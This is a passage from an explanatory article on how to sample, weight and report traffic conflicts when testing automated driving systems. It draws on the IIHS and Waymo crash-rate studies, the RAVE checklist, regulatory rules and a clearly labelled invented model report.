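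| It will be better in another place or with another road-user mix | Results within each kind carry over, and the tester knows the new shares | None without outside information |

Even the claim that the system worked in these events can be wrong, for instance if the recorded road users would have reacted differently to the ADS. Software whose timing varies slightly between runs may also pass a test once and fail it the next time.

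One genuine success is enough to show that a system can handle some events of a kind. An availability sample can show this for the kinds it happens to contain, and a demonstration sample is better because it covers every kind on the developer's list. A success can mislead, though, if it depended on something peculiar to the test. For example, Waymo's early slowing for the hidden child mannequin supports a claim only about children the car's sensors have already detected. Similarly, if engineers tune the software until it passes 60 recorded conflicts, the passes are real, but they are weak evidence about how it will handle the next conflict.

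A demonstration sample gives failure rates only for the cases somebody chose, so it doesn't support a claim about the failure rate in each class unless the tester draws cases at random within each class. For an average across the ODD, the tester also needs each class's share on the road, and these shares were enough to reverse the order of methods A and B. The tester doesn't need the shares to show that a system is at least as good as the comparison driver on average if it is at least as good in every class and both meet the same conflicts. The average will be wrong if the sample omits a class, if the comparison driver's figures come from different roads, or if the ADS provokes conflicts that human drivers don't.

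### What a test without failures proves

Suppose the true failure rate in pedestrian conflicts is *p*, and a tester draws *n* of them at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Conflicts without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
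| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ten clean tests are therefore weak evidence of safety. A system that hits one pedestrian in five would still pass all ten about 11% of the time. In the imaginary city, human drivers crash in 6% of their pedestrian conflicts, and the tester would need 49 clean tests to show that the ADS does better. A proportional sample would need 980 conflicts to include 49 with pedestrians. About 1.2% of the city's pedestrian conflicts end in a serious injury, and showing that the ADS does better than that would take 249 pedestrian conflicts without one. A single failure in 60 tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 4.9% to 7.7%.

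These limits assume that the conflicts were selected at random. Suppose half of the city's pedestrian conflicts happen at night, and the tester drew all 60 from the daylight ones. The daylight failure rate is then below about 5%, but the system might fail every time at night, so the limit for all pedestrian conflicts is about 52%.

Similar events also provide less information than independent ones. If the 60 conflicts come from six junctions, ten from each, and outcomes at the same junction have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 32 independent conflicts, and the limit rises to about 9%. Sixty variations on a single recording could provide little more information than one conflict.

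The number of classes matters too. A developer with 60 clean tests in each of 35 classes can't say with 95% confidence that every class has a failure rate below 5%, because with so many classes, there is a good chance that one with a higher rate passes all its tests. The developer can say with 95% confidence that every class has a failure rate below about 10%.

### Whether a general claim needs a representative sample

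Engineers may object that they want to know how the system works, which doesn't depend on sampling. Epidemiologists have debated this point at length. In *Why representativeness should be avoided*, Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) accept that opinion polls and public-health work may need representative samples, but call representativeness "not a reasonable aim for a scientific study". They point out that immunologists choose very unrepresentative hamsters for their studies. On this view, general statements about nature come from well-controlled comparisons, while a representative sample leads to statements about a particular population at a particular time.

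In the British Doctors Study, described in Bit by Bit's *Nonrepresentative*, Richard Doll and A. Bradford Hill followed about 25,000 male doctors and helped to show that smoking causes cancer. Male doctors are a poor sample of the British population, but comparing those who smoked with those who didn't was informative, and smoke damages other people's lungs in much the same way. The same sample would have been useless for estimating how many people in Britain smoked.

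Elwood (2013), in *On representativeness*, largely agrees and argues that the need for a representative sample depends on the study's purpose. A study of cause and effect needs, above all, a valid comparison between its participants, and doctors routinely apply trial results to patients in other countries many years later. Representativeness is "critical" for a study that measures how often something occurs.

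Ebrahim and Davey Smith (2013) object that a selected sample can bias comparisons within it. In a large American cohort of volunteers, heavy drinkers had a reduced risk of stroke, although alcohol raises blood pressure, a major cause of strokes. Heavy drinkers who volunteer for a health study may well be richer, fitter and less likely to smoke than most heavy drinkers, while moderate drinkers who volunteer differ less from other moderate drinkers. These differences could explain the apparent benefit of drinking. Ebrahim and Davey Smith conclude that researchers should decide whether a sample needs to be representative based on the research question, rather than always avoiding or insisting on representativeness.

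Epidemiologists also disagree about whether a representative sample helps when an effect differs between groups. Stang and Jöckel argued that it does. Rothman, Hatch and Gallacher (2014) replied in *Representativeness is not helpful in studying heterogeneity of effects across subgroups* that researchers who want to know how an effect varies should design the study to examine each subgroup. In their earlier rebuttal, they had recommended oversampling groups that research had neglected. The argument for stratified samples in driving is similar.

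Some results in driving are as general as Rothman and colleagues could wish. A car's braking distance at a given speed and deceleration is the same in Chandler and San Francisco. Whether an ADS is safer than a human driver is much less clearly a general fact of this kind. Let *h*ᵢ be the share of human drivers' crashes that belong to class *i*, and *θ*ᵢ the crash rate of the ADS in that class divided by the human rate. The overall ratio is

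*R* = Σ *h*ᵢ*θ*ᵢ.

If the ADS halves the crash rate in every class, *R* is 0.5 for any mix of classes, so estimating it doesn't require a representative sample. But *R* depends on the mix if *θ*ᵢ differs between classes.

A developer can use a demonstration sample to check whether the effect is stable, but only across the classes in the sample. Similar results for cars, cyclists and pedestrians on foot are some reason to expect the same for people in wheelchairs, but that class still needs its own test. Small samples also make effects look more stable than they are. With ten conflicts in each class, the difference between a ratio of 0.3 in one and 0.9 in another could easily be mistaken for chance.

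The objection about volunteers applies strongly to cars on the road, because drivers choose when to switch a system on. Tesla published crash rates for its driver assistance system, Autopilot, that were much lower than those for Teslas without it. But people used Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. When Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher, adjusted the figures for road type and driver age, Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared. The objection applies less to simulations that test two systems on identical conflicts, since no driver chooses when each system is used.

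Differences in road type alone can make an assistance system look much safer than it is. Suppose every car, assisted or not, has 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 on city streets. If 90% of assisted miles and 40% of unassisted miles are on motorways, the assisted rate is 0.65 crashes per million miles and the unassisted rate is 1.4. The system appears to prevent 54% of crashes even though it prevents none.

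### Transportability

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim studied when researchers can use an effect measured in one population to calculate the effect in another, which they called transportability. Their method is to draw a diagram of what causes what and mark every point where the two populations might differ. The diagram then shows whether the available data can correct for those differences.

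If two cities differ only in how common each kind of conflict is, the tester can reweight the first city's ratios *θ*ᵢ by the second city's shares *h*ᵢ. But the cities may also differ in how conflicts turn into crashes. If drivers in the second city follow more closely, an ADS that brakes early will get hit from behind more often there, which changes *θ*ᵢ. Reweighting can't correct for that unless the tester has also measured following distances and knows how they affect the result.

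Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani (2025), in *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, use the same kind of diagram to define a representative sample. The sample and the target population must share the same causal structure and match on the other direct causes of the outcome and of each intermediate step. More distant causes need not match. For an ADS, the sample would have to match the new city in road wetness, because wet roads lengthen braking distances. It would not have to match on the day of the week if the day affects crashes only through traffic and traffic already matches.

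On this account, both sides of the epidemiologists' debate are partly right. A sample that overrepresents rare conditions is better for learning how an effect changes with those conditions, while one that matches the population is better for estimating the average effect there. But if the researcher knows how common the conditions are in the population, Sikorski and colleagues consider the unrepresentative sample always preferable. This supports drawing equal numbers from each class and weighting the results by each class's share on the road, provided those shares are reliable.

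A shared causal structure is a hard condition to meet. One example is efavirenz, an HIV drug that American regulators approved in 1998 after tests in the United States. It caused more problems in Zimbabwe, where many people carry a gene variant that slows the breakdown of the drug. Even a perfect random sample of Americans could not have supplied this information about Zimbabweans.

### Waymo's crashes in four cities

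Robotaxis that already carry passengers provide the best evidence of average performance. An analyst can count every crash over a known number of miles, and the count reflects conflicts that the cars' own driving avoided or provoked. However, it is hard to say how far the result generalizes.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024. The researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. They therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, counting "maybe" as yes. They excluded freeways for both groups because the driverless cars did not use them at the time.

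| | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

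The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction runs from 60% to 75%, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The Austin result, however, rests on only two crashes. If crash counts follow a Poisson distribution, Waymo's true rate in Austin could be anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. Teoh told ABC7 San Francisco (*Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026) that there was not enough data from Austin for a fully accurate comparison.

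Phoenix and San Francisco have enough crashes to show a real difference in this measure. If Waymo had reduced crashes by the same percentage in both cities, the Phoenix result would have implied about nine police-reportable crashes over Waymo's miles in San Francisco, but there were 25. If Waymo's cars had instead crashed as often per mile as in Phoenix, there would have been about 18, which is closer. Waymo's crash rate varied less among the three larger cities than the human rate did.

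Much of the difference may therefore come from the human figures. Human drivers had 3.3 reported crashes without an injury per million miles in Phoenix, compared with 1.1 in San Francisco. Drivers in Arizona had to report damage above $300, while California's threshold was $1,000, so some of this gap is probably due to reporting. Such rules affect crashes with injuries less, and the reductions in those crashes are much more alike, at about 81% in Phoenix, 75% in San Francisco and 78% in Los Angeles. Those figures are based on only seven, five and two Waymo crashes, though, so large differences between the cities could go undetected.

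### How the mix of miles changes a pooled figure

The 68% figure compares crash rates from different mixes of cities. Los Angeles accounted for 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's, while San Francisco accounted for 12% of the human miles and 32% of Waymo's. Applying each city's human crash rate to the miles Waymo drove there corrects for this difference. At those rates, human drivers would have had about 192 crashes, so Waymo's 64 are a reduction of 67%. Matching by year as well as city gives 69%, so the mismatch makes almost no difference here.

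A change in where Waymo drives could have a much larger effect on the pooled figure. If 80% of its miles had been in San Francisco and the rest in Phoenix, and each city's crash rates had stayed the same, the pooled reduction would have been 48%, even though the cars drove no worse. A trend in the pooled figure can therefore reflect changes in where a company drives as much as changes in its software.

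The road-user mix is a harder problem because the Waymo count includes very few crashes with people outside cars: one with a pedestrian, three with cyclists and one with a motorcyclist. For cyclists, Waymo's crash rate was 1.19 times the human rate, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so three crashes are too few to show whether the cars are better or worse than human drivers around bicycles. The comparison may also be unfair to Waymo, because companies had to report even very minor contacts with cyclists.

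This uncertainty hardly affects the pooled figure in American cities, where cyclists are involved in about 1% of police-reported crashes. In a city where they are involved in 20%, it would be the largest source of uncertainty. If the ratios from the IIHS study carried over exactly, Waymo's overall crash rate there would be 52% below the human rate, but the interval for cyclists alone would allow an overall reduction anywhere from 2% to 68%. The study is therefore good evidence that Waymo had fewer crashes on the streets where it drove, but weak evidence about cities where cyclists are involved in many of the crashes.

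### How far the IIHS result can be trusted

The estimated reduction in crashes depends on the judgement of which incidents a person would report. Of 372 incidents with driverless Waymo cars, the researchers judged 25 reportable, 39 possibly reportable and 308 too minor. At the overall human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes, so counting only the 25 gives a reduction of 88%. If the 39 are counted too, the advantage would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308, which seems unlikely.

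The researchers also checked their judgements against mentions of police involvement, which appeared in 16% of the incidents they had dismissed, 42% of the possible ones and 68% of the reportable ones. They take this as a sign that their count is conservative. But across all companies, those percentages correspond to about 180 incidents with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, a count based on police involvement would be about 83, and the reduction would be 59%. Police may also be more likely to come when a robotaxi is involved, so 59% could be too low.

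The human benchmark covers a wider area than the one the robotaxis drove in. In the San Francisco region, it includes Oakland and other surrounding cities, while Waymo drove roughly within San Francisco. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Nobody publishes mileage broken down by speed limit, darkness or weather, which is needed to correct for those conditions. The average human driver is a modest standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues defend the comparison as a measure of how people actually drive, and say that beating the benchmark does not by itself make a fleet "safe".

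Empty cars affect the injury figures. Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, but 31 of the 64 cars in the crash count had nobody inside. About 81% of the crashes with empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with occupied cars. If crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as those with occupied cars, the reduction would have been roughly 74%. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California still carry no passenger. Putting fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it isn't evidence of better driving, and empty trips may add traffic.

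Crash rates also omit other kinds of failure, so "better on average" applies only to the outcomes counted. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, told ABC7 San Francisco that the study's scope was too narrow, citing a traffic jam involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July.

### Waymo's own figures and matched benchmarks

Waymo's latest figures cover more than five times as many miles. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company announced in September 2026 that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the 271 million miles mentioned at the start. With an 82% reduction, that implies about 185 actual crashes, compared with an expected 1,026. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, adds that the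 gaps were larger for pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the unfavourable cyclist figure in the IIHS study look more like chance.

Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports a reduction that implies Waymo's cars were in only about three such crashes. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99% through chance alone. Even 85% is a large improvement, as long as the human benchmark is right.

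The 82% reduction is almost identical to the 81% that IIHS found for injury crashes, but Waymo's figures imply 3.8 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, while IIHS used 1.5. Part of the difference probably comes from unreported crashes, which Waymo's researchers estimate and add to the human total. The two studies also cover different years and areas. Each study is internally consistent, but dividing Waymo's rate from one by the human rate from the other would give a badly wrong answer.

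In *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) describe how Waymo's researchers construct a human benchmark. The benchmark should match the ADS fleet on place, road type and vehicle type, and its crashes and miles must come from the same roads. They criticize an earlier comparison for counting human crashes on every type of road but miles only on roads maintained by the city. Weather, traffic density and time of day also affect crash rates, but none of the earlier studies they reviewed controlled for these, mostly because the mileage data lack such detail.

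They also warn against comparing a fleet's rate of crashed cars with a human rate of crashes. Suppose human drivers in a town have 100 two-car crashes over 100 million miles. That is one crash per million miles, but two crashed cars per million miles. A fleet that drove exactly like them would also have two crashed cars per million miles, and would look twice as dangerous if that rate were compared with the human rate of one crash per million miles.

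Matching the benchmark makes the claim about the fleet's existing roads more reliable but does not extend it to other companies. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator to voluntarily publish its driverless mileage. The IIHS researchers counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, a former rival, and 10 involving Zoox, another robotaxi company, but could not calculate a crash rate for either.

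A matched benchmark can't supply results for new kinds of road either. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo has since expanded to 11 American cities, and it also reports a recall of almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones. The IIHS study had no freeway miles, so reweighting its results could not have predicted this problem.

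## How to report the mix of road users and scenarios

"The system avoided a collision in 53 of 60 conflicts" could support a very modest claim or a fairly strong one, depending on where the 60 conflicts came from. Authors can usually explain this in about a page. They should define the target population precisely enough for someone else to decide whether an event belongs to it. They should also give the source and dates of the recordings, how they chose the events, and how many were left after each filter, since filtering can raise or lower the score.

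The most useful way to report the mix of road users and scenarios is a table with a row for each combination of road user and conflict type. Each row gives the number of events available, the number used, the real-world share of such events with its source, and the result with an uncertainty interval. Below the table, authors should give the pooled result twice, once with all events counted equally and once weighted to real-world shares. If the shares are unknown, authors should say that no weights exist, so that readers don't mistake the unweighted result for a forecast of real-world performance.

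*From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, by Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, comes close to this kind of reporting. The paper looks for the pedestrian crashes that Euro NCAP's braking tests should reproduce. It lists the years and sample size of each source, marks the samples that were not random, and shows the effect of weighting. In the raw German GIDAS data, 69% of pedestrian crashes involved a pedestrian crossing in front of a car going straight. Weighting the sample to match German police reports reduced this to 52% and raised the share of crashes with reversing cars from 7% to 17%. The raw figures are based on 2,696 crashes and the weighted figures on 1,975, so the 721 missing crashes may explain part of the change.

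Missing counts can make even a simple percentage hard to interpret. For example, the table in Kusano and colleagues' paper lists ten cases for the earlier figure of 24% for pedestrians hidden by a yielding vehicle. They reviewed 57 near-crashes, but ten is 24% of about 41, and the paper does not account for the other 16. Ten out of 57 would be 18%, which is still far above the 1% in police reports, so the main finding holds.

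### Five layers of a conflict

One way to define the rows is to use the typology that Kusano and colleagues developed at Waymo, which describes each conflict in five layers. The right-hand column below classifies the earlier example of a pedestrian who walks out from behind a yielding van.

| Layer | What it records | Hidden pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict partners | The two road users or objects, from nine classes | Light vehicle and pedestrian |
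| Conflict group | The general layout, from 16 groups | Crossing road |
| Conflict perspective | Each partner's movement, from over 100 types | Car going straight, pedestrian crossing its path |
| Role | Who started the conflict and who had to respond | Pedestrian is initiator, ADS car is responder |
| Contributing factors | What helped to cause it, from ten groups | Limited visibility and change in intent |

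The van contributes to the conflict by blocking the view and by slowing down, which prompts the pedestrian to cross. This prompting counts as a change in intent in the typology. Several factors can apply to one conflict, so their percentages may add up to more than 100.

Every conflict has exactly two partners, one of which may be an animal or a kerb. If a taxi has to brake behind the ADS car, that second conflict gets its own entry in the front-to-rear group, with a reaction to a prior event as its contributing factor. Authors therefore need to say whether they counted conflicts or whole incidents.

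Reports also need to define their road-user classes. Kusano and colleagues count a skateboarder as a pedestrian but someone on a motorized scooter as a cyclist. A cyclist who rides off the sidewalk into a crosswalk remains a cyclist, but they put the conflict in the same "crossing road" group as conflicts with pedestrians. Another team could reasonably make different choices and get a different mix from the same video.

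Nine classes of partner and 16 groups give 144 combinations, far too many for a sample of 60 conflicts. The first two layers are usually enough for the main table, with a further split where a contributing factor, such as a blocked view, makes the conflict much harder. Authors can put the full classification of each event in an appendix. Outsiders can't reproduce Waymo's third layer exactly because the paper doesn't list all the perspectives.

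### What "vulnerable road users" hides

Researchers often group pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as "vulnerable road users" because none of them is protected by a car body. But they tend to get hit in different ways. Kusano and colleagues classified fatal US collisions with cars and other light vehicles from 2016 to 2020, mostly on urban roads with speed limits up to 45 mph.

| Type of fatal collision | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Motorcyclists |
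|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing in front of a car going straight | 68% | 40% | 13% |
| Hit by an oncoming car turning left | 4% | 3% | 42% |
| Hit from behind by a car going the same way | 5% | 24% | 4% |

A developer could test an ADS on 100 vulnerable road users, all of them pedestrians crossing the road, and learn nothing about how it handles left turns in front of motorcyclists. To turn safely, the system has to judge the speed of a small, fast vehicle coming towards it, which is a very different task from noticing someone about to step off a kerb.

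The mix of pedestrian collisions also changes with severity. When the pedestrian was crossing and the car was the responder, the pedestrian ran out or appeared from behind an obstruction in 42% of minor collisions but only 17% of fatal ones. A table of real-world shares should therefore state the severity of the events it counts.

### How counting rules change the mix

The mix also depends on how researchers detect and count conflicts. In *PRISA*, Bang, Abubakr and colleagues (2026) tested software that finds conflicts using roadside lidar, which measures distances with laser light. They used recordings of two intersections from a public dataset and ran the software at a third intersection, in Chattanooga, Tennessee.

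When one vehicle was following another, the software calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. For other pairs of road users, it predicted both paths and estimated the time between one road user leaving the area where the paths overlapped and the other entering it. It flagged a conflict when either time was below 1.5 seconds.

| | Intersection 2 | Intersection 3 | Chattanooga |
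|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes analyzed | 3.5 | 4 | 10 |
| Pairs of vehicles, one following the other | 284 | 307 | 257 |
| Pairs of vehicles crossing or changing lanes | 218 | 96 | 783 |
| Pairs of a vehicle and a vulnerable road user | 168 | 175 | 6 |

The public intersections had 44 to 48 conflicts a minute between vehicles and vulnerable road users, while Chattanooga had 0.6. Bang and colleagues attribute the low figure to Chattanooga's separate signal phases for pedestrians. The vulnerable group at the public intersections included motorcyclists as well as pedestrians and cyclists, so readers can't tell how many conflicts involved pedestrians.

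The ranking of the intersections also depends on the measure. Chattanooga had the fewest pairs of following vehicles but about eight times as many crossing pairs as Intersection 3. Some of those crossing conflicts were false, because the software initially predicted that slowing or turning cars would go straight.

Changing the unit of counting also has a large effect. The software checked the traffic five times a second, so a longer conflict could be detected several times. In Chattanooga, following vehicles made up 25% of the pairs in conflict but 51% of the detections. Changing the threshold has an even larger effect. Raising the time-to-collision limit from 0.5 to 4 seconds, with the other limit kept at 1.5 seconds, would increase the share of following conflicts from 13% to 71% of all detections at that intersection. Because the same traffic can produce such different results, a reported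 mix means little without the measure, the threshold and the unit of counting.

### What carries over from the RAVE checklist

The closest guidance for such reports concerns crashes that automated vehicles have already had. *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) makes 15 recommendations for comparing the crash rates of deployed ADS fleets with a human benchmark. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. The authors come from universities, insurance organizations and companies such as Waymo and Cruise. They deliberately leave out near-crashes and other measures that don't involve a crash, but most of their advice can be adapted.

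| RAVE recommendation | For a sample of selected conflicts |
|---|---|
| 1. Align the ADS and benchmark data | Test both drivers on the same conflicts |
| 2. Aim for accuracy, but err against the ADS | Count an unclear outcome as a collision |
| 3. Favour directly measurable outcomes | Report contact before estimated injury |
| 4. Consider transforming outcomes | Document any injury model or weights |
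| 5. Quantify uncertainty | Give an interval for each class |
| 6. Cite all data sources | Add the number lost at each filter |
| 7. Describe what the data contain | Give the table of road users and conflicts |
| 8. Describe the deployment | Name the software version and the ODD |
| 9. Document each step | State the selection rule |
| 10. Document limitations | Include the kinds of event that are missing |
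| 11. Use past research and justify the scope | Explain why any class was left out |
| 12. Ask specific questions | Name the target population |
| 13. Match conclusions to the design | Don't present a demonstration as a forecast |
| 14. Be careful across severity levels | Don't infer fewer deaths from near-crashes alone |
| 15. Give incidents per unit of exposure | Give failures per 100 conflicts |

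The last recommendation prevents the common misreading that equal increases in miles per crash mean equal reductions in crashes. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash reduces the crash rate by 50%, but going from 750,000 to 1 million reduces it by only 25%. "Conflicts per failure" would mislead readers in the same way.

The checklist requires authors to name their sources, dates and sampling scheme, but only recommends a table comparing the contents of the two datasets. A recommendation may be enough when a study counts every crash over a known distance, but the table should be required when the authors picked the events themselves, because they also chose the mix. The checklist also has no item for the number of events removed by each filter, or for whether engineers had already tuned the software on the same events.

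### Deciding the mix before seeing the results

*Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a 2026 paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues for a vehicle-safety conference, asks developers to publish how far, where and when their vehicles drive. American crash reports for ADS vehicles don't include mileage. All five authors work for Waymo, which already publishes its mileage and would therefore look good by this standard, but the data also make it easier for others to find faults in Waymo's claims.

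A useful proposal for samples of conflicts is to publish the benchmark early, ideally before the vehicles have driven any miles. Researchers would specify their questions, data sources, outcomes and adjustments in advance, and estimate how much data they need. For a conflict test, they would fix the classes, the quotas and the real-world shares before running the software. Otherwise a developer could try several sets of weights and publish the one with the best score.

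Scanlon and colleagues also recommend choosing the reporting window in advance, such as one software version, the most recent miles or everything the fleet has driven. Similarly, if engineers run 30 conflicts in a conflict test, repair a fault and then run the other 30, the pooled score would describe neither version of the software. They also encourage separate results for different types of crash, which they call "performance lenses". Their paper is about crashes on public roads, so it gives no advice on choosing or weighting test conflicts.

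An ISO standard for retrospective studies is in development, with the RAVE checklist as one of its starting points.

### What regulators ask for

The European Union's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles have been in force since 2022. According to their preamble, manufacturers must document that the system is free of unreasonable risk "in the relevant scenarios" and throughout its lifetime. A manufacturer could meet this requirement by covering the relevant scenarios without reporting how common each one is.

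The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). As of early December 2026, the regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object, so the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. UN Regulation 157, which is already in force, covers only automated lane-keeping.

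The new regulation relies less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, in-service monitoring, and a safety case, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) treats the test scenarios' coverage of the ODD as important information for this argument. For requirements without a strict metric, the manufacturer shows how the system responds to relevant scenarios, and a stratified demonstration sample is well suited to this.

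The assessor also runs confirmatory tests. According to a European Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the choice of scenarios depends on the ADS feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. An SAE proposal from April 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would let assessors point out missing scenarios, request more evidence and vary the tests to check that the manufacturer's evidence is "representative and able to support the safety case". The summary of the SAE proposal does not define "representative". A table of road users and conflicts would help an assessor check coverage and proportions. The guidance meant to help authorities interpret the rules was still a draft in 2026, with further revision planned for a September meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

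### A model report on 60 conflicts

Everything in the following study is invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target population | Conflicts started by another road user, with a car as responder, on one city's streets with limits up to 30 mph in 2025 |
| Source and dates | Cameras and lidar on 40 taxis, March to December 2025 |
| Definition of a conflict | Contact expected within 1.5 seconds unless someone acts, counted once per pair of road users |
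| Selection rule | Random draw within each class, with quotas set in advance and events the engineers had not seen |
| Filters | 900 events flagged by software, 310 confirmed on video, 190 reconstructed, 60 tested |
| Source of road shares | 500 conflicts counted in 200 hours of uncut video from 16 randomly chosen places in the city |
| System tested | One software version in simulation, with other road users following their recorded paths |

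The results table shows how many conflicts of each type reached each stage.

| Conflict | Confirmed | Reconstructed | Tested | Road share | Avoided | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 120 | 96 | 15 | 50% | 14 | 68–99.8% |
| Car turns across path | 80 | 44 | 15 | 30% | 14 | 68–99.8% |
| Cyclist crosses | 35 | 17 | 10 | 8% | 9 | 55–99.7% |
| Cyclist ahead moves out | 15 | 9 | 5 | 4% | 5 | 48–100% |
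| Pedestrian crosses in full view | 31 | 18 | 10 | 4% | 9 | 55–99.7% |
| Pedestrian crosses from behind a vehicle | 22 | 5 | 5 | 2% | 2 | 5–85% |
| Motorcyclist, any conflict | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2% | Not tested | None |
| Total | 310 | 190 | 60 | 100% | 53 | |

The unweighted result is 53 of 60, or 88%. Weighted by the road shares of the six tested classes, it is 92%, with a 95% interval of about 80% to 97%. Including the untested motorcyclists would put the estimate between 90%, if the system hit all of them, and 92%, if it hit none. The 95% interval accounts for chance in which conflicts were drawn for testing, but not for errors in the road shares or bias in which events the researchers could reconstruct.

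That bias may be serious for hidden pedestrians. The researchers could reconstruct 80% of the conflicts with a braking car but only 23% of those with a hidden pedestrian, probably the ones in which the taxi's sensors had seen the pedestrian for longest. The system's true success rate with hidden pedestrians may therefore be lower than two in five. A single row for vulnerable road users would have shown 25 of 30 collisions avoided, giving readers no reason to suspect a problem.

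An abstract would overclaim if it said, "Tests on 60 real-world conflicts show that our system prevents 88% of urban collisions and protects vulnerable road users." The 88% depends on the quotas and is a share of conflicts, most of which human drivers would have resolved without a collision. The system also hit three of the five hidden pedestrians, and the tests included no motorcyclists.

A sound version would be: "In simulation, we replayed 60 conflicts recorded in one city. The system avoided a collision in 53 of them, but in only two of the five in which a vehicle hid pedestrians. When we weighted the results by how often each type of conflict occurs locally, the system avoided a collision in 92% of conflicts (95% interval 80–97%). This estimate excludes conflicts with motorcyclists, which we did not test."

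### Confidential data, small cells and unknown frequencies

The table needs only counts, and authors can describe places and dates broadly, which reduces the risk of revealing trade secrets or identifying people in the recordings. Waymo publishes its mileage as totals for small areas of the map, which protects individual trips. Scanlon and colleagues describe PARTS, a partnership between the US government and carmakers with nearly 70% of the American market. An independent organization, MITRE, handles the data so that competitors can't identify one another's results. A developer who can't publish the counts could let an independent reviewer check them. If nobody outside the company can see the mix, the developer should limit its claims to the individual events.

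Small cells produce wide intervals. The result for hidden pedestrians, two of five, has an interval from 5% to 85%, so authors may want to combine it with the result for pedestrians in full view, nine of ten. The combined result, 11 of 15, would look more precise but would conceal the difference between the two groups. That difference might be due to chance, since a result at least this unfavourable to hidden pedestrians would occur about 8% of the time if both groups were equally difficult. It is still worth showing, because developers can use it to decide what to test next. Authors who need to merge classes should decide which ones before seeing the results. If a small cell could identify someone, they can make the place or date less specific and keep the type of road user.

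The real-world frequencies are often unknown, in which case authors can enter "unknown" in the table and calculate the weighted result for several plausible mixes. The RAVE checklist, by Scanlon and colleagues, gives a precedent from crash research, in which Blanco and colleagues applied low, medium and high corrections for unreported crashes. In the model study, if hidden pedestrians accounted for 10% of conflicts instead of 2%, with correspondingly fewer braking cars, the weighted result would fall from 92% to 88%. If the conclusion is the same for every plausible mix, the exact frequencies matter little. If it changes, authors should report the results for each class and leave out the weighted result.
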